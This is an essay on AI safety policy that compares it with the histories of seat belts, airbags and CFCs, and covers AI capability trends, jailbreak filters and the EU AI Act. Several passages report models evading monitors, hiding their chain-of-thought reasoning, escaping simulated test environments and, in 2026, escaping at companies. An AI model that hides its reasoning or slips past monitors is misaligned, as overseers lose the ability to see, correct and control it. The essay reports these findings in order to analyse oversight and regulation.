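Carmakers developed the seat belt without a law requiring it. Volvo even let competitors use its three-point design, which holds the chest as well as the hips, for free. But most American cars had no belts until states began to require them in the early 1960s, and in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. New York made drivers wear seat belts in 1984, and other states followed. By 2012 the rate of use had reached 86 per cent, according to the magazine Safety+Health.

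Airbags took longer because the industry fought them. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and concluded that buyers didn't want them, while safety campaigners complained that dealers had hardly tried to sell them. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or self-fastening belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had cancelled it without good reason, and remarked that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

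A new rule in 1984 made it hard for carmakers to avoid installing some kind of automatic protection, and then the market began to help. Lee Iacocca had lobbied President Nixon against airbags in 1971 as president of Ford, but as chairman of Chrysler he made them standard and advertised them. Most new cars had airbags by the time the law required them in 1997. Buyers were willing to pay for airbags, but most carmakers learned this only under legal pressure.

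NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Kahane's *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (2015), an earlier study for the agency, covered the technologies behind 26 of those standards. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports that the study counted 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them by seat belts. Not all of these lives were saved because of the law, since some carmakers would have fitted belts anyway.

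Airbags were saving more than 2,000 Americans a year by the mid-2000s, so each year that carmakers and the government delayed them eventually led to up to 2,000 deaths that airbags would have prevented.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | Chemists working for General Motors develop CFCs, which become common in refrigerators, sprays and foam |
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs will damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light |
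| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| About 1981 | DuPont, the largest producer, winds down its search for substitutes |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| 1986 | DuPont resumes its search |
| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, at first to halve CFC production by the late 1990s |
| 1996 | Rich countries end almost all production |
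| 2010 | Developing countries do the same |

DuPont began looking for substitutes after the 1974 warning, when American regulators were considering restrictions. It largely stopped after Ronald Reagan won the presidency and new rules looked unlikely. Its chemists had found promising compounds, but these would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would pay extra for a refrigerator that worked no better. DuPont resumed the search once the ozone hole and treaty talks made restrictions likely again, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years. By that estimate, it might have had them by 1986 if it had kept working in 1981.

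DuPont had also voluntarily promised, in newspaper advertisements in 1975, to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. In early 1988 three senators asked it to keep that promise. Its chairman refused on 4 March, saying the evidence wasn't strong enough. A scientific panel led by NASA published stronger evidence on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop. It probably had commercial reasons too, since CFCs had become a cheap commodity and a phase-out would create a market for substitutes in which DuPont was well placed.

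Consumer pressure reduced some CFC use without a law. American shoppers began to avoid aerosol sprays in the mid-1970s, and the household products company S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs three years before the ban. Shoppers could read the label on a can, and the replacement propellants were cheaper. Consumer pressure was less suited to refrigerators, because hardly anyone chose one by the gas inside it, and changing that gas cost more.

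The Montreal Protocol protected companies that gave up CFCs against competitors that didn't. DuPont had large European rivals that could have taken its customers if the United States had restricted CFCs alone. The treaty limited trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out unattractive, much as leaving FINRA is for a broker. Governments could also tighten the targets without negotiating a new treaty, and within five years they had turned a plan to halve production into an almost complete ban.

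This fix came 22 years after the warning but was still mostly in time, because CFCs damage the ozone layer slowly. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

In both histories, companies invented the fix and the law brought it into general use. The threat of a law could be enough to make companies start working on a fix, but only while they believed the threat.

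### How fast AI is improving

AI is changing much faster than cars or refrigerants did. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

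Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. METR (2026) had earlier reported a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year.

The rate of growth seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

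A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models managed in practice and 41 times what Google's managed. At METR's doubling rate, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. If real work stayed 18 months behind METR's trend, safety researchers would have extra time, but practical abilities would rise just as fast. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would mean that practical abilities are also rising more slowly than the trend suggests.

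METR's study of Anthropic, by contrast, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, but METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

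### Filters have improved, but monitoring is getting harder

Filters that block dangerous biological requests are the clearest case of progress. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. As far as anyone knows, nobody had yet used a chatbot to make one, so these safeguards arrived before the harm.

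The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tries to get past such protections. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on work with more than 30 systems. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which the UK government called a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies.

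A 40-fold improvement in the filters would raise the time needed to get past them from ten minutes to almost seven hours. That should stop a curious teenager, but a determined group can spend a weekend on the problem. An attacker whose AI agent searches 40 times as fast would again need only ten minutes. The filters therefore have to keep improving just to stay as useful as they are now.

Monitoring is getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning and stop the agent in time. For example, if an agent in a test writes that it will copy the answers from a private folder, the monitor can block it before it opens the folder. If the agent writes nothing, the monitor sees only an agent opening a folder, which agents do routinely.

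In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, described how this kind of oversight could weaken. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. On METR's trend, time horizons would have grown almost fourfold in the seven months between the two reports.

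AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. AISI doesn't think any other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

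OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers used indirect measures, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as capabilities grow. This gives some support to the limit on perplexity that OpenAI's leaders proposed later that month, and to Kaplan's worry about extra reinforcement learning.

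OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers in September even though it was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often, but that this was unintended.

Safety fixes can reach users faster in AI than in cars. A rule for new cars doesn't change the old ones, so airbags took decades to become common on the road. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can install a better filter for every customer in a day. It can't do this for models that people have downloaded, and fast installation doesn't help when nobody has invented a fix.

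### Which fixes have paying customers?

| Problem | Who would pay for a fix | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful or made-up answers | Customers | Large gains since training on human feedback, though models still make things up |
| Help with biological weapons | Hardly any customers; developers pay to avoid a disaster and the blame for it | Filters are much harder to get round, but not secure |
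| Agents that enter other systems without permission | Business customers, in part | Labs have tightened monitoring, but agents escaped at several companies in 2026 |
| Reasoning that people can't monitor | Mostly the developers themselves | Getting worse |
| Control of AI far more capable than people | No customers yet | No proven method |

Money explains part of this pattern. Progress has been greatest on the problem that annoys the most customers and slight on the one with no customers. But the biological filters, which Anthropic had promised in advance, improved even though they bring in almost no sales.

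Filters are also an easier technical problem. A developer can add one to a finished model and find out within days how well it withstands attacks. Readable reasoning depends on how the developer builds and trains the model, and some of the changes that make a model more capable also make its reasoning harder to follow. Customers may prefer models with those changes, because a model that writes less before answering can be faster and cheaper to use. More money would therefore help with monitoring, but might not be enough unless developers also gave up some performance.

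AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) concluded that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk. It added that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. AISI offered to help companies develop better practices but did not seek to impose them.

### Law takes years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became law in 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The earlier of these two new dates is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

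The 16-month delay to those duties is long by AI standards. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow about 22-fold in that time, from 27 hours to almost 600, or about 15 working weeks.

Slow legislators were only partly to blame for the delay. The Commission wanted a postponement largely because the industry-dominated bodies that Thomas describes hadn't finished the technical standards. Letting industry write the details, as supporters of supervised self-regulation want, doesn't guarantee speed.

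High-risk uses also differ from the dangers of frontier models. The EU did not postpone the duties it placed on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. But the 2021 proposal hardly dealt with such models. The Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Legislatures can move faster when the rule is simple or the harm is obvious. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the outcry over Grok's sexualised images. That was quick for a law, but the victims had already been harmed. In California, SB 53 took effect less than two years after the introduction of the state's first frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 was in force before the attack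 on Hugging Face but did not prevent it.

### Could AI do the safety research?

If AI speeds up research on capabilities, it might speed up research on safety just as much. It already does some safety work. People can't realistically read everything that thousands of agents do, so developers use other AI models to watch them. AI should also be good at attacking a filter thousands of times and reporting what gets through, because a computer can check the results.

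Choosing what to test is harder to automate. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Current models may be better at improving known safeguards than at inventing new ones.

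Even if AI greatly speeds up research, safeguards might still arrive too late. Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away and the safeguard against it is 18 months away, leaving people unprotected for six months. If AI doubles the speed of all the work, the ability arrives in six months and the safeguard in nine, so the gap shrinks to three months. But suppose ten of the safeguard's 18 months are spent on work AI can't speed up, such as a laboratory trial. AI then halves only the other eight months, so the safeguard takes 14 months while the ability still arrives in six, and the gap grows to eight.

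Researchers would also have to trust the models that helped them, and a model that hides its reasoning is a poor choice for checking whether other models do the same.

### Do organisations slow the danger down?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but companies would still need years to test them on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, regulators have longer than METR's chart suggests.

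This argument works best for harms that depend on adoption. An AI system can't unfairly reject job applicants until employers buy it, and many employers take years to change how they hire. The argument works less well for attacks such as the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't require any customer to adopt anything first. Biological weapons are somewhere in between, because an attacker with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

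Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. They want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. This could include fixing vulnerable software faster or checking orders for synthetic DNA. These defences would help no matter which developer's model an attacker used, even if the attacker had downloaded the model and removed its filters.

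Resilience has its own funding problem, though. A bank will pay to protect its computers, but no single company has much reason to pay for a whole country's defence against a pandemic. Governments would probably have to fund much of that defence, and they can be slow too.

### Can a late law be worse than no law?

A law that arrives late may require companies to guard against outdated dangers, leaving them less time to address current ones. It may also contain mistakes. Early American airbags had to protect people who weren't wearing seat belts, so manufacturers designed them to inflate with great force. These airbags killed more than 290 people, many of them children, with some of the deaths occurring after regulators allowed gentler designs in 1997. If the same requirement had taken effect sooner, it could have killed more people.

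But airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives, and regulators could correct the requirement. The Montreal Protocol worked even better, because governments could tighten it as evidence and substitutes improved. These cases support passing laws that set a goal early and let a technical body change the details, rather than waiting until the details are right, which might never happen in AI.

Postponing a law can also weaken its effect before it applies. A company that spent heavily to meet the EU's August 2026 deadline gained little over a competitor that had done nothing and hoped for a delay. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes once it no longer expected new rules, and AI companies could put off expensive safety work if they come to expect repeated delays.
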